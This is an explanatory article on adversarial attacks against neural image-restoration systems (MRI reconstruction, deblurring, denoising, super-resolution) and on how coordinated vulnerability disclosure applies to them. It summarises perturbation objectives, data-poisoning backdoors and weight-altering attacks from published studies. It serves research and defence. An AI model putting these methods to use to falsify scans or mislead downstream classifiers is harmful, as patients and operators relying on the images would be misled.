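# Disclosing Attacks on Safety-Critical Image Restoration Systems

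## What is an image restoration pipeline, and why does disclosing its flaws raise a problem?

Image restoration recovers a clean or detailed image from a degraded or incomplete measurement. It includes removing noise, sharpening blurred images, enlarging small pictures and computing a medical scan from raw sensor data. A restoration model is usually part of a pipeline that runs from the sensor, through the model, to the person or program that acts on the image. A radiologist may read the result, or a second program may search it for vehicles, and often neither receives the raw measurement. Neural networks now do much of the restoration, and researchers have published attacks that make those networks produce wrong images. Disclosure concerns whom the researchers tell about such an attack, when, and in how much detail.

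*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) describes one such attack. An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, raw data called k-space, and a neural network computes the picture from them. The attack changes the k-space data by an amount too small to see, and the network then draws a short white line into the scan at a place the researchers chose. They tested the attack on brain and knee scans from fastMRI, a public data set, against two widely studied networks, UNet and E2E-VarNet, and posted their code.

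The reasons for publishing are defensive. The algorithm can produce faulty scans in bulk, which other researchers could use to train a detector. They could also use it for adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it resists them better. A scanner maker could run it against its own software before release. But the algorithm accepts any false detail that someone can draw, and the paper suggests a further experiment in which a real meniscal tear, a cartilage injury, is copied into the scan of a healthy knee. This would give engineers a more realistic test, but it would also show someone with access to the raw data before reconstruction how to fake a diagnosis. Such work is called dual-use because it can be used for both protection and harm.

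### Why restoration involves guessing

Most restoration tasks fit a single equation:

y = Φx + e

Here x is the true image, written as a list of n pixel values, and y is the list of m numbers the sensor recorded. The matrix Φ describes what the sensor does to the image, and e is noise. Restoration is an inverse problem because it works backwards through the equation, from y to x.

Often m is smaller than n, so there are fewer equations than unknowns. Buğday and colleagues say a fully sampled MRI scan would take several hours, compared with the few minutes patients usually spend in the machine, so scanners deliberately skip many of the frequencies. Suppose a sensor records only the average of two neighbouring pixels, and that average is 50. The pixels may both be 50, or one may be 0 and the other 100. More generally, adding any pattern v with Φv = 0 to x leaves the noiseless measurement unchanged,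 so the data alone cannot determine which image is the true one.

Something other than the data has to settle it. Classical methods look for the image x that minimises

½‖y − Φx‖² + λR(x)

The first term keeps the image consistent with the measurement. The second, the regulariser, penalises images that are unlikely under some simple rule, such as that real images have few abrupt changes. λ sets the balance between the two terms. A neural network can map y directly to an image, or it can supply only the regulariser. In the MoDL framework, it supplies the regulariser, which penalises the difference between x and a copy of x that a trained network has denoised.

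Either way, the method guesses much of the missing detail from patterns in its training images. These guesses are usually good, which is why the restored images look so attractive, but the bad ones tend to be plausible too. Buğday and colleagues reproduce two examples from earlier work: a brain scan with an extra sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface) and a knee scan that has lost the evidence of a meniscal tear. Researchers call such errors hallucinations.

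The main tasks differ in what the sensor loses.

| Task | What goes wrong in the measurement | A safety-critical use |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Φ leaves the image alone; the noise e is the whole problem | CT scans at a low radiation dose |
| Deblurring | Φ smears each pixel over its neighbours | Scans of patients who move |
| Super-resolution | Φ blurs the image and discards pixels | Aerial surveillance |
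| MRI reconstruction | Φ turns the image into frequencies and drops many of them | Diagnosis from a shortened scan |
| Deraining and dehazing | Streaks or scattered light vary across the picture, so the equation fits only loosely | Driving in bad weather |

The evidence that anyone relies on restoration is stronger for medicine than for aerial surveillance or driving. GE HealthCare and Siemens Healthineers both sell learned reconstruction products for MRI scanners, called AIR Recon DL and Deep Resolve. Claims about aerial surveillance mostly come with little evidence. Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid (2026) write in *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* that imaging pipelines for satellite and aerial reconnaissance often include super-resolution, but one of the two works they cite for this is about ultrasound. Yan (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms*,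 lists autonomous vehicles as an application of deep learning in general, not of restoration specifically. Papers on removing rain and haze commonly cite driving as a motivation, but that isn't evidence that any car on the road runs such a model. Armed forces and carmakers rarely publish their pipelines, however, so they may use restoration despite the thin public record.

### What counts as an attack

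An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model's output wrong. Write F for the restoration model, so that F(y) is the image it produces from the measurement y. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise d(F(y + δ), F(y)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The function d measures how much two images differ, often by their squared pixel differences. The bound ε limits the size of δ, commonly by capping the change to any single value, and the attacker sets ε low enough that the altered input looks untouched.

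Attackers usually find δ by repeated small steps. The attacker begins with a random δ, runs the model, and computes the gradient, which shows how the output error would respond to a change in each input value. The attacker then moves each value a fixed step in the direction that increases the error, trims anything that exceeds ε, and runs the model again. Buğday and colleagues repeat this cycle 150 times. Their attack is targeted, so it instead minimises the output's distance to a chosen false image inside a small region and to the ordinary reconstruction everywhere else.

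Yan measures the distance from the attacked output to the true image x, whereas the formula above measures the distance to F(y). Yan's measure therefore includes the model's ordinary errors as well as those the attack causes. The formula above isolates the effect of the perturbation and doesn't require a true image, which nobody has for a hospital patient. For attacks on denoisers, Yan also requires δ to average zero, as natural noise roughly does, because adding a constant only brightens the picture.

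The search for a worst case matters because random noise is a much weaker test. *RefSR-Adv* (2026), which attacks super-resolution models that take detail from a second, sharper picture, compared random noise with a computed perturbation at the same bound, 8 grey levels out of 255. The computed perturbation badly degraded the models' output, while random noise had little effect.

Most research on adversarial perturbations concerns classifiers, models that assign an image to a category. A classifier's error is a wrong label. It called the scan healthy or it did not, and the attacker's success rate is a simple count. A restoration model returns thousands of pixel values, all of them slightly off even on a good day, so somebody has to decide how much error is too much and which errors matter. The customary yardstick is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

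PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image, and MSE is the mean of the squared differences between two images. A higher PSNR means the images are closer. A typical error of about 8 grey levels per pixel gives 30 dB, and an error of 0.8 gives 50 dB.

PSNR averages error over the whole image, so it can fail to reflect errors a doctor would care about. If a false line 20 pixels long and 2 wide is drawn into a 320 by 320 pixel image, with each pixel in the line wrong by 200 grey levels, the PSNR is about 36 dB. That is a better score than the 30 dB for a faint overall grain that no radiologist would mind.

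Attacks also differ in the access they require. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model, including its gradients, as the MRI attack does. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs or less. The attacker may query the model many times and adjust δ after each answer, or may compute δ on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. Yan notes that white-box attacks are usually much stronger, which makes them the natural choice for a tester. But a real intruder is less likely to have the access they require, unless the product contains a model that anyone can download.

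Other attacks begin before the model goes into use. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that a trigger in the input later sets off. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues point out that backdoors and perturbations both require the attacker to tamper with inputs while the system is running. Their own method, AdvSR, instead alters the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so the attacker doesn't need to touch the input. They trained super-resolution models to produce images that look good but lead a downstream model, in this case a classifier that takes the restored image as input, to label a warplane as a tractor trailer. Attackers could exploit the habit of downloading pretrained models from public repositories, so a warning might need to reach the repository as well as the company that built the system.

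### How software flaws reach the public

Security researchers met the same difficulty with ordinary software long ago. Their standard answer is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), which means telling those who can fix a flaw first, and the public after an agreed time. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that announcing a problem without offering a remedy can give attackers the advantage until a remedy arrives. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration has built CVD into its guidance on medical devices.

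Suppose a researcher finds that the control console of an MRI scanner accepts commands from any computer on the hospital network. The researcher reports the flaw to the manufacturer with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce it. If the manufacturer does not answer, or if several manufacturers use the same faulty component, a coordinator can help. In the United States, the coordinator may be CERT/CC or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* explicitly covers medical devices.

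The manufacturer then writes and tests a fix during a private period, or embargo. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, or on another date that it negotiates with the reporter. CERT/CC concedes that 45 days is hard for a large organisation to meet, but a longer embargo is not always safer. In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), CISA, the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners warn that attackers may find the flaw independently and that an embargo with many participants is likelier to leak. Publication ideally follows once a fix exists and, under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, after users have had time to install it.

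An older name for roughly this practice is "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* explains that the centre avoids the term because vendors and finders disagree about what is irresponsible. Vendors say it is publishing without a patch, while finders say it is patching slowly.

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue that gives each known software vulnerability an identifier, so that people have a common way to refer to it. One example is CVE-2019-20634, which concerns an e-mail security product built on a classifier, not a restoration model. Authorised organisations, many of them suppliers of the affected products, assign the identifiers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses "in a Product" that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality,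 integrity or availability. The rules also permit, but do not require, an identifier for a product that someone has modified to contain a backdoor.

Many CVE records also carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In the current version, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical. The score measures a flaw's severity, and *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that it "is not a measure of risk". The score does not show how many hospitals run the scanner or whether anyone is attacking it. A government analyst may not have checked the score, either. After CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, NIST (2026), the standards institute that runs the database, stopped analysing every entry and no longer routinely adds its own score when the submitter has supplied one.

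The procedure assumes that there is someone to receive the report. CISA's guide quotes the CVE Program's definition of a supplier, an entity "typically responsible for and capable of investigating vulnerability reports" and developing fixes. The procedure also assumes that the supplier can reproduce the flaw, since engineers must observe a flaw to repair it, and that a fix or some other mitigation is possible, since otherwise the private period serves no purpose.

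The MRI attack meets these conditions only in part. Anyone with the code and the data can reproduce it on the two networks that Buğday and colleagues tested. But those networks are research models that no vendor supports as a product, and according to the paper, no effective method yet exists for detecting or preventing hallucinations. Commercial scanners may or may not share the weakness. Researchers with a result like this have no obvious person to tell privately and no patch to wait for, but they still have to decide how much to publish.

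## What have attacks on restoration models shown?

Researchers have attacked restoration models by perturbing the image or measurement being restored, or a second image that some models also use as input, and by altering the model itself. The results range from visibly ruined images to plausible medical scans that contain a false detail. In nearly all the experiments, the attacker had knowledge or access that an outsider would first have to obtain.

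### False detail in MRI scans

Early attacks on MRI reconstruction mostly tried to make the whole image as wrong as possible. *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations* (Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues, 2022) targeted the parts a doctor would look at. It used fastMRI knee scans, with a companion set of labels that marks injuries with boxes, and searched for noise that would distort the reconstruction inside those boxes. The noise in each of the scanner's several receiver coils could reach at most 2.5% of the strength of that coil's signal, which is similar in scale to the thermal noise present in every scan.

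A senior radiologist helped interpret the results. One patient had a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament, inside the knee. With 2% noise, the UNet image could be mistaken for an acute injury, and the E2E-VarNet image for an old tear. In another knee, the attack made a ruptured ligament look more even and better defined, so a radiologist might miss the rupture. Rotating the simulated patient by less than 5 degrees also blurred a ligament, though rotations generally did less damage than noise. These are selected examples, and nobody measured how often radiologists would misread such scans. The researchers also shrank both networks to fit their graphics cards, so the figures may not hold for the full-size versions.

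Buğday and colleagues went further in 2026 by choosing what the false detail would be. Their attack solves this problem:

minimise ‖m ⊙ (F(z + δ) − t)‖² / |m| + ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (F(z + δ) − F(z))‖² / |1 − m|, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here z is the k-space data, and F, δ and ε are defined as before. The target t is the ordinary reconstruction with a short white line drawn in the centre. The mask m is 1 for pixels in the region around the line and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The first term measures how far the output is from showing the line, and the second measures how much the rest of the picture has changed.

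|m| and |1 − m| are the numbers of pixels in the two regions. Dividing by them gives both regions equal weight, however small the mask is. A mask of 400 pixels covers less than 0.4% of a 320 by 320 image. Without the division, the search could score well by keeping the rest of the picture intact and ignoring the line.

The bound ε is one millionth, in the units of the raw data, and each step of the search moves a value by a tenth of that. Every k-space value is a complex number, but the attack changes only the real part, which Buğday and colleagues found was enough.

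A bound in raw units doesn't show whether anyone could see the change. To check, they converted the clean and attacked data into images by zero-filling, the simplest form of reconstruction, which sets the missing frequencies to zero before the conversion. They then compared the clean and attacked images, and did the same with the networks' reconstructions.

| Network and scans | PSNR between clean and attacked inputs (dB) | PSNR between clean and attacked reconstructions (dB) |
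|---|---|---|
| UNet, single-coil knee | 55.60 | 34.24 |
| UNet, multi-coil knee | 50.35 | 28.48 |
| UNet, multi-coil brain | 61.72 | 26.00 |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil knee | 50.69 | 31.70 |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil brain | 60.10 | 41.72 |

Nearly identical inputs produced different reconstructions. For brain scans reconstructed with UNet, the typical error grew from less than 0.1% of the maximum pixel value in the inputs to about 5% in the reconstructions. The effect varied widely among these scans, with a standard deviation of 11 dB after reconstruction.

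The largest drops in PSNR are too big to come from a short false line alone. The line in the earlier example still left a PSNR of about 36 dB, so a figure of 26 or 28 dB means that the picture also changed elsewhere, even though the second term of the loss penalises this. Buğday and colleagues saw such changes in the images they inspected. The knee joint often changed shape, and what looked like extra sulci appeared in brain scans.

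They take the very low final loss, around 10⁻⁸ or less, as a sign of success. But squared error depends on the pixel units, and a typical error of 5% is far from a close match. The attack often falsifies a scan, but it gives the attacker less control over the false result than its design suggests.

The tampering in the table above is easy to measure because there is a clean scan to compare with. A hospital has no such scan, so Buğday and colleagues tried a check that doesn't need one. They reconstructed the same data by total variation (TV) minimisation, a classical method that penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and compared the network's image with the TV image. If tampering increased the difference between the two images, a simple threshold would detect it. They measured that difference with PSNR, a normalised form of pixel error, and with the structural similarity index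 (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and texture and equals 1 for identical images.

All three measures failed to detect the attack. Their scores for clean and attacked scans overlapped almost completely, apart from a peak in SSIM for brain scans processed by UNet that did not recur elsewhere. A likely reason is that the two methods already disagree about clean scans by more than the false detail adds. The attack was not designed to evade these measures, so an adaptive attack might be even harder to detect. Buğday and colleagues didn't train a neural network as a detector, because they expected attackers to adapt to it.

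The clinical evidence is weaker than in the 2022 study. A plain white line doesn't resemble any particular disease, and copying a real tear into a healthy knee has only been proposed. Buğday and colleagues judged the images themselves, and no radiologist read clean and attacked scans without knowing which was which, so their claim that the distortions could mislead an expert is plausible but untested.

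They also conclude that ordinary noise can easily cause hallucinations. The experiments give little support for this, since they searched for the worst perturbation within the bound, and random noise may almost never take that form.

### Is classical reconstruction more stable?

The detection test relied on the idea that TV minimisation doesn't hallucinate the way a network does. Researchers have argued about this since at least 2020, when Vegard Antun and colleagues reported in *On Instabilities of Deep Learning in Image Reconstruction and the Potential Costs of AI* that tiny perturbations could cause severe errors in the output of neural networks. The same perturbations hardly affected ℓ1 minimisation, a classical method that looks for an image that a few simple wave patterns can describe. Hospitals commonly use methods of this type.

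Antun and colleagues computed their perturbations for the networks and then tried them on the classical method. In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021) computed a separate perturbation for each method they tested: UNet, E2E-VarNet, ℓ1 minimisation and an untrained network, which fits itself to a single measurement without any training images. Every method was vulnerable to a perturbation made for it. Perturbations made for UNet had a fairly mild effect on ℓ1 minimisation, and vice versa. Antun and colleagues could therefore have got their result even if the classical method was no safer.

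The experiment used only ten knee images, and Darestani and colleagues decline to rank the methods by it. The search for a perturbation can get stuck before it finds the worst one, so a method may look more robust only because its worst perturbation is harder to find.

Genzel, Macdonald and März reached a more favourable conclusion about networks in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2020; journal version 2022). They attacked more than 25 networks and a classical method, TV minimisation, on simulated problems and fastMRI data, and found the networks at least as robust in every setting.

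They chose TV minimisation as the benchmark because it comes with a guarantee. Under suitable assumptions about the sensor, and for images with few abrupt changes,

‖x − Rec(y)‖ ≤ C · η

where Rec(y) is the reconstruction, η is the largest permitted size of the noise and C is a small constant. The error can grow at most in proportion to the noise. That still leaves room for harm, and Genzel and colleagues found that computed noise hurt TV minimisation more than random noise did. Buğday and colleagues present the guarantee as seemingly at odds with the vulnerability that Darestani and colleagues found. The two are compatible, because a method can have a limit on its worst error and still do badly within that limit. The two studies also tested different classical methods.

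Genzel and colleagues suggest that training explains part of the disagreement. The networks that Antun and colleagues attacked seem to have been trained on measurements without noise. In Genzel and colleagues' experiments, networks trained that way could become unstable, and adding random noise to the training data effectively remedied this. They do not claim that every network is stable.

The damage also depends on what the attack targets. Genzel and colleagues reported that perturbations left diagnostically relevant regions largely unaffected. Morshuis and colleagues found much greater damage at the same noise levels when they aimed the attack directly at those regions.

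There is also disagreement about how to measure robustness. Most studies measure how much the pixels change. *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (2024) notes that classical methods of this family are provably robust under a different measure, which combines how well the new image still fits the data with the Bregman distance, a measure of difference derived from the regulariser. A classical method can be stable by that measure even when the pixels in its output change noticeably.

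Nina Gottschling and colleagues connected the problem to the measurement itself in *The Troublesome Kernel* (2025). The kernel is the set of patterns v that the sensor can't record, so Φv = 0. According to the summary by Buğday and colleagues, the paper's theorems cover many reconstruction algorithms besides neural networks and show that better performance raises the probability of hallucination. This makes intuitive sense, since restoring unrecorded detail means guessing.

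The experiments that attacked both networks and classical methods don't support the view that only the networks are unstable. Buğday and colleagues think the literature leans towards that view, though they add that there is no consensus. Replacing a network with a classical method would protect a scanner against some perturbations made for the network, but it would reduce image quality, and an attacker could compute new perturbations for the replacement.

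### Photographs that look clean but mislead

Attacks can replace the main subject of a photograph. *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring* (Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller, 2022) describes attacks that made deblurring networks turn a woman into a baby and an elephant into a tiger. The perturbation changed no pixel value by more than 4 grey levels out of 255.

On blurred faces, the network MPRNet normally matched the true image at 26.81 dB, where higher means closer. Under attack, its output matched the attacker's chosen image at 26.80 dB and the true one at only 9.77 dB, so it reproduced the attacker's image about as accurately as it normally restored the true one. A more local attack changed the number on a speed-limit sign from 30 to 90.

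MPRNet has to infer the blur from the picture. Two other networks were given the blur as well, and they resisted wholesale changes of content. In one network's output, the false speed limit was barely visible even when the attacker could change pixel values by 12 grey levels. When the blur is unknown, a larger number of sharp images are consistent with the blurred one, so an attacker has more possible outputs to aim for. But the more resistant networks were also trained with noise, so the experiment can't show whether their resistance came from that training or from being given the blur. It used only ten source images, and every attack was white-box.

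*MIGA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tries to make a denoiser produce a picture that looks clean but misleads a downstream model, whereas the attacks above try to produce a particular picture. It balances three aims: the perturbed input should look like the original noisy photograph, the denoised output should look like a clean reference picture, and the downstream model should get the wrong answer.

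The experiments tested four denoisers on photographs from ten categories, with ResNet-50, a standard classifier, as the downstream model. One denoiser, AFM, was designed to resist adversarial attacks. PSNR here compares the denoised picture with the original clean photograph.

| Denoiser | Classifier accuracy, ordinary input | Classifier accuracy, attacked input | PSNR, ordinary input (dB) | PSNR, attacked input (dB) |
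|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xformer | 84.73% | 35.23% | 23.63 | 25.64 |
| Restormer | 89.85% | 51.54% | 22.36 | 30.77 |
| PromptIR | 85.77% | 21.31% | 22.83 | 24.20 |
| AFM | 86.43% | 42.99% | 23.01 | 31.28 |

Most of the loss in accuracy came from the denoiser. With Xformer, the perturbation lowered the classifier's accuracy on the noisy photographs only from 83% to about 75%, but accuracy after denoising was 35%.

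Surprisingly, the attack raised the restored images' PSNR, the usual measure of picture quality, so a check based on PSNR would rate the attacked output higher. This is partly because the attack's search compared the output with the clean photograph, which an attacker with only a noisy camera image wouldn't have. For attacks on a known classifier, Li and colleagues propose using the denoiser's ordinary output instead, but their experiments used the clean photograph. The attacked pictures would probably look worse in practice.

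If the attacker doesn't know what the downstream model does, MIGA uses a second picture with altered content as a guide. A separate network estimates the mutual information, which is how much information the output still shares with the original, and MIGA searches for a way to reduce it.

This attack worked best on text. In photographs with altered text, a text-reading program measured how closely the wording in the denoised image matched the attacker's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.57 to 0.83. It still reached 0.73 without the mutual information term, which suggests that pulling the output towards the altered picture accounted for much of the increase. When the attacker tried to replace other content in a picture, the score for matching the intended edit rose only from 0.23 to 0.24.

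Li and colleagues illustrate the danger with a diagram of an automated car that misreads a road sign. Their experiments contained no driving system.

### A tampered reference image

*RefSR-Adv* perturbs only the reference, a second image that its target models use for fine detail. The low-resolution input is unchanged, so a digital signature on it would still be valid. Users also seldom look at the reference, which is an auxiliary file.

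A 50-step search pushes the model's output as far as possible from its normal result. On CUFED5, a data set of ordinary photographs, the attack reduced the PSNR of a model called DATSR from 27.76 to 17.12 dB, measured against the true high-resolution images.

Decibels are logarithmic, so the drop is larger than it may look. MAX is the same in both figures and cancels, which leaves the ratio of the squared errors:

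10^((27.76 − 17.12) / 10) = 10^1.064 ≈ 11.6

The attacked output had roughly 11.6 times the squared error of the ordinary output. The typical error per pixel grew about 3.4 times (the square root of 11.6), from around 10 grey levels to around 36. Random noise in the reference image lowered DATSR's PSNR by only 0.14 dB.

Among the other models, SSMTF lost 9.25 dB, MASA 4.96 dB and TTSR 3.56 dB. *RefSR-Adv* attributes the difference to how each model processes the reference. TTSR and MASA shrink it first, which smooths away much of a fine perturbation, while DATSR and SSMTF use it at full resolution. References that closely resemble the scene give the models the most detail, but they also made the attack on DATSR more damaging. It lost 10.64 dB with the most similar references and 8.63 dB with the least similar.

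The attack can cause large errors, but a person would often notice them. The low-resolution input still fixes the layout of the scene, so the attack produces chaotic texture and no new object. The experiments did not include a downstream model, which might react differently. They were also white-box, and *RefSR-Adv* describes making the perturbations work across different models as an unsolved problem.

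### Altered models

AdvSR, the weight-altering method of Duba-Sullivan and colleagues, trains a super-resolution model with this loss:

L = L_class + λ · L_image

L_image measures how far the enlarged picture is from the true one. L_class measures how far a downstream classifier's predictions are from the labels the attacker wants. Those labels are correct for every category except warplanes, which the attacker relabels as tractor trailers. The weight λ sets the balance between image accuracy and fooling the classifier.

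The method worked well when the classifier had only five categories. In a test with 50 images per category, images restored by an altered version of SwinIR, a super-resolution model, led the classifier to label 40 of the warplanes (80%) as tractor trailers, compared with 4% for a version trained without the attack. The altered model's PSNR was 27.59 dB, slightly better than the other model's 27.34 dB, and accuracy on the other categories was 98% for both. A buyer who checked image quality, or tested the classifier on every category except warplanes, would have found nothing unusual.

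With 20 categories, the share of warplanes labelled as trailers fell to 26%, or 13 of 50. The classifier mislabelled 60% of the warplanes, compared with 10% with the unaltered model, so the attack prevented correct labels more often than it produced the label "trailer". The images were also visibly worse, with odd colours and artifacts. SwinIR's PSNR fell from 26.05 to 20.57 dB, which means the squared error was about 3.5 times as large.

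The number of categories may not be the only cause. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues also cut the relative weight of image quality to a quarter for this test, because warplanes made up a smaller share of the training images. A different weighting might have produced better pictures and fewer wrong labels.

All the results come from one classifier and one pair of categories, and the attackers trained their models against the same classifier they used in the test. Nobody has shown that the altered weights would work against a different classifier. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues also did not test whether a buyer could remove the behaviour by training the model further on clean data.

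A backdoor requires less control over the model but more control over its input. *BadSR* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can only publish a training set and wait for someone to use it. Super-resolution models learn from pairs of low- and high-resolution pictures, and the attacker alters both pictures in some pairs. The attacker adds a faint trigger to the low-resolution picture and changes the high-resolution one so that a neural network would extract features from it like those of a target image, while a person would still see roughly the original. A model trained on these pairs learns to add features of the target whenever its input contains a trigger.

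With 10% of the training pairs poisoned, the backdoor worked on about 81% to 90% of triggered pictures across five models and three test sets. A separate neural network, which was right about 92% of the time, judged whether the target had appeared. The models behaved almost normally on clean pictures. SwinIR, for example, lost only 0.07 dB on one standard test. The triggered outputs contained features of the target but seldom a complete copy, and these features were enough to make downstream classifiers mislabel 67% to 79% of the outputs.

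The poisoned training pictures are less well hidden than Guo and colleagues suggest when they call the altered high-resolution pictures almost identical to the originals. The PSNR between the two is 28.97 dB, which is far better than the 5.25 dB of an earlier attack but still corresponds to a typical error of about 9 grey levels. The SSIM is only 0.69. Someone who compared the pictures with the originals could find the altered ones.

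AdvSR and BadSR suit different attackers, since only BadSR requires access to the input once the system is running. Computing a trigger took about 71 seconds per picture on a data-centre graphics card, so attacking live video this way would be hard.

### Access and effects compared

These studies show that the methods work on research models. None of the studies attacked a commercial restoration product, which would have its own training data and processing steps and might not fail in the same way.

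| Attack | What the attacker needs | Main effect | Commercial restoration product tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues, deblurring | Full knowledge of the model; control of the blurred picture | A different face, animal or speed limit | No; four research networks |
| Morshuis and colleagues, MRI | Full knowledge of the model; control of the k-space data | Distorted ligaments that could suggest a wrong diagnosis | No; reduced versions of two research networks |
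| Buğday and colleagues, MRI | Full knowledge of the model; control of the k-space data | A chosen false line, often with wider distortion | No; two pretrained research networks |
| Li and colleagues, denoising | Full knowledge of the denoiser; control of the noisy picture; the classifier or an altered picture as a guide | Clean-looking pictures that mislead a classifier or show different text | No; four research denoisers |
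| *RefSR-Adv*, super-resolution | Full knowledge of the model; control of the reference picture | Ruined texture, with the layout intact | No; four research models |
| Duba-Sullivan and colleagues, super-resolution | Control of the model's weights before delivery; a copy of the classifier | Wrong labels for one category | No; three research models |
| Guo and colleagues, super-resolution | Control of about 10% of the training data; a trigger in the input later | Features of a target image, and wrong labels downstream | No; five research models |

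## What do defenders gain from a published attack?

Papers that describe attacks usually justify publication by arguing that it will make models more robust. Buğday and colleagues used their MRI attack to test one way of detecting tampering. The detection method failed, and they left adversarial training with the attack for others to try. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues hope that AdvSR, which alters a super-resolution model's weights, will motivate research on defences. A published attack could help an engineer measure how badly a model can fail, choose between models, train a more robust one or detect tampering. The evidence is good for measuring how badly a model can fail and much weaker for the other uses.

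### Measuring and comparing models

An attack finds one perturbation, and the error that perturbation causes is a lower bound on the worst possible error. A successful attack therefore proves that a model is fragile, but the model may still be fragile if the attack fails.

Agnihotri, Gandikota and colleagues (2023), in *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration*, attacked deblurring networks with perturbations of about 8 grey levels. One of them, Restormer, normally scored 31.99 dB on a standard set of blurred photographs. Its score fell to 11.36 dB after 5 steps of the attacker's search, 9.05 dB after 10 and 7.59 dB after 20. An engineer who tested the network with only 5 steps would have estimated the typical pixel error at about 69 grey levels, but 20 steps could raise it to about 106.

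Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, and they would have made the less robust model look better. NAFNet, a simplified relative of Restormer, scored higher than Restormer on unattacked photographs (32.87 dB) but lower under the 20-step attack (5.81 dB).

However, a robustness comparison is only as reliable as the attack it uses. Agnihotri and colleagues also tested a network whose design lies between NAFNet and Baseline, an earlier simplification of Restormer. With the perturbation limited to about 2 grey levels, this intermediate network looked the most robust of the three after one attack step, at 25.14 dB against 22.54 for NAFNet and 21.38 for Baseline. After five steps it was by far the worst, at 8.56 dB against 18.46 and 16.99, so a benchmark based on the one-step attack would have ranked the least robust model first.

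The in-between network also did little to sharpen ordinary blurred photographs. Stability is easy if quality doesn't matter, since a program that returned its input unchanged would be very stable. A robustness score therefore means little without the score on clean images.

The choice of attack can change the ranking too. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification and Fine-tuning for Robust UDC Image Restoration*, attacked seven networks that clean up pictures from cameras under phone screens. Under PGD (projected gradient descent), the step-by-step search described earlier, a network called DISCNet did best by a wide margin, at 30.17 dB. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works, DISCNet fell to 15.16 dB, below UFormer's 17.75 dB. A buyer who had seen only the PGD results could have been badly misled about DISCNet. The figures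 don't show which attack is stronger in general, because the two attacks limit the perturbation in different ways.

These studies mostly used general attacks developed for classifiers. Agnihotri and colleagues also used CosPGD, a newer attack for models that predict every pixel, which gives less weight to pixels it has already ruined. Against Restormer it gained almost nothing over plain PGD (7.59 dB after 20 steps, compared with 7.58), but against NAFNet it was clearly stronger at 5 and 10 steps. A new attack can improve a measurement, but defenders can often learn most of what they need from methods that have been public for years.

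### Weak attacks and weak benchmarks

The best evidence that weak attacks mislead defenders comes from research on classifiers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and at least partly defeated all of them. Most of the defended classifiers were no more accurate under attack than undefended ones.

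Almost all the designers of these defences had tried adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed with knowledge of the defence. But they had often reused an attack that defeated some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. One of the thirteen defences kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Small changes to the input then made the output change abruptly, so an attacker could no longer use the gradient to work out which way to move. The classifier looked robust because the gradient-based search failed, but an attacker can get round this by using a search that needs only the model's outputs.

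Tramèr and colleagues needed no new technical tools to attack thirteen defences. They chose a suitable objective for each defence, kept the attack as simple as possible and included the whole defence in the calculation. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

Attack code is of limited use to a defender because a script tests only one way of searching for a weakness. A designer who tunes a model until the script fails may have blocked that search without removing the weakness. An account of how the attackers found the weakness, including what they tried without success, may be more useful. Tramèr and colleagues wrote their paper this way because earlier work had usually presented only the final, successful attack.

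Nobody has published a comparable audit of thirteen restoration defences, so their failure rate may differ. But attackers search for perturbations in much the same way for both kinds of model, so a restoration defence tested only against standard attacks deserves similar caution.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the use that attack papers mention most often. Agnihotri and colleagues left half of each training batch unchanged and attacked the other half. The training adjusts the network's weights θ to

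minimise Σᵢ L(F(yᵢ), xᵢ) + Σⱼ L(F(yⱼ + δⱼ), xⱼ)

where i runs over the clean images, j runs over the attacked ones and L is the error against the true image x. A multi-step search for every δⱼ would have been slow, so they took a single step of size ε in the direction that increases the error.

The training made Restormer much more robust to the 20-step attack, raising its score from 7.59 to 21.58 dB. Its score on clean photographs fell by 1.74 dB, which means about 49% more squared error. NAFNet lost more quality on clean photographs and gained much less under attack.

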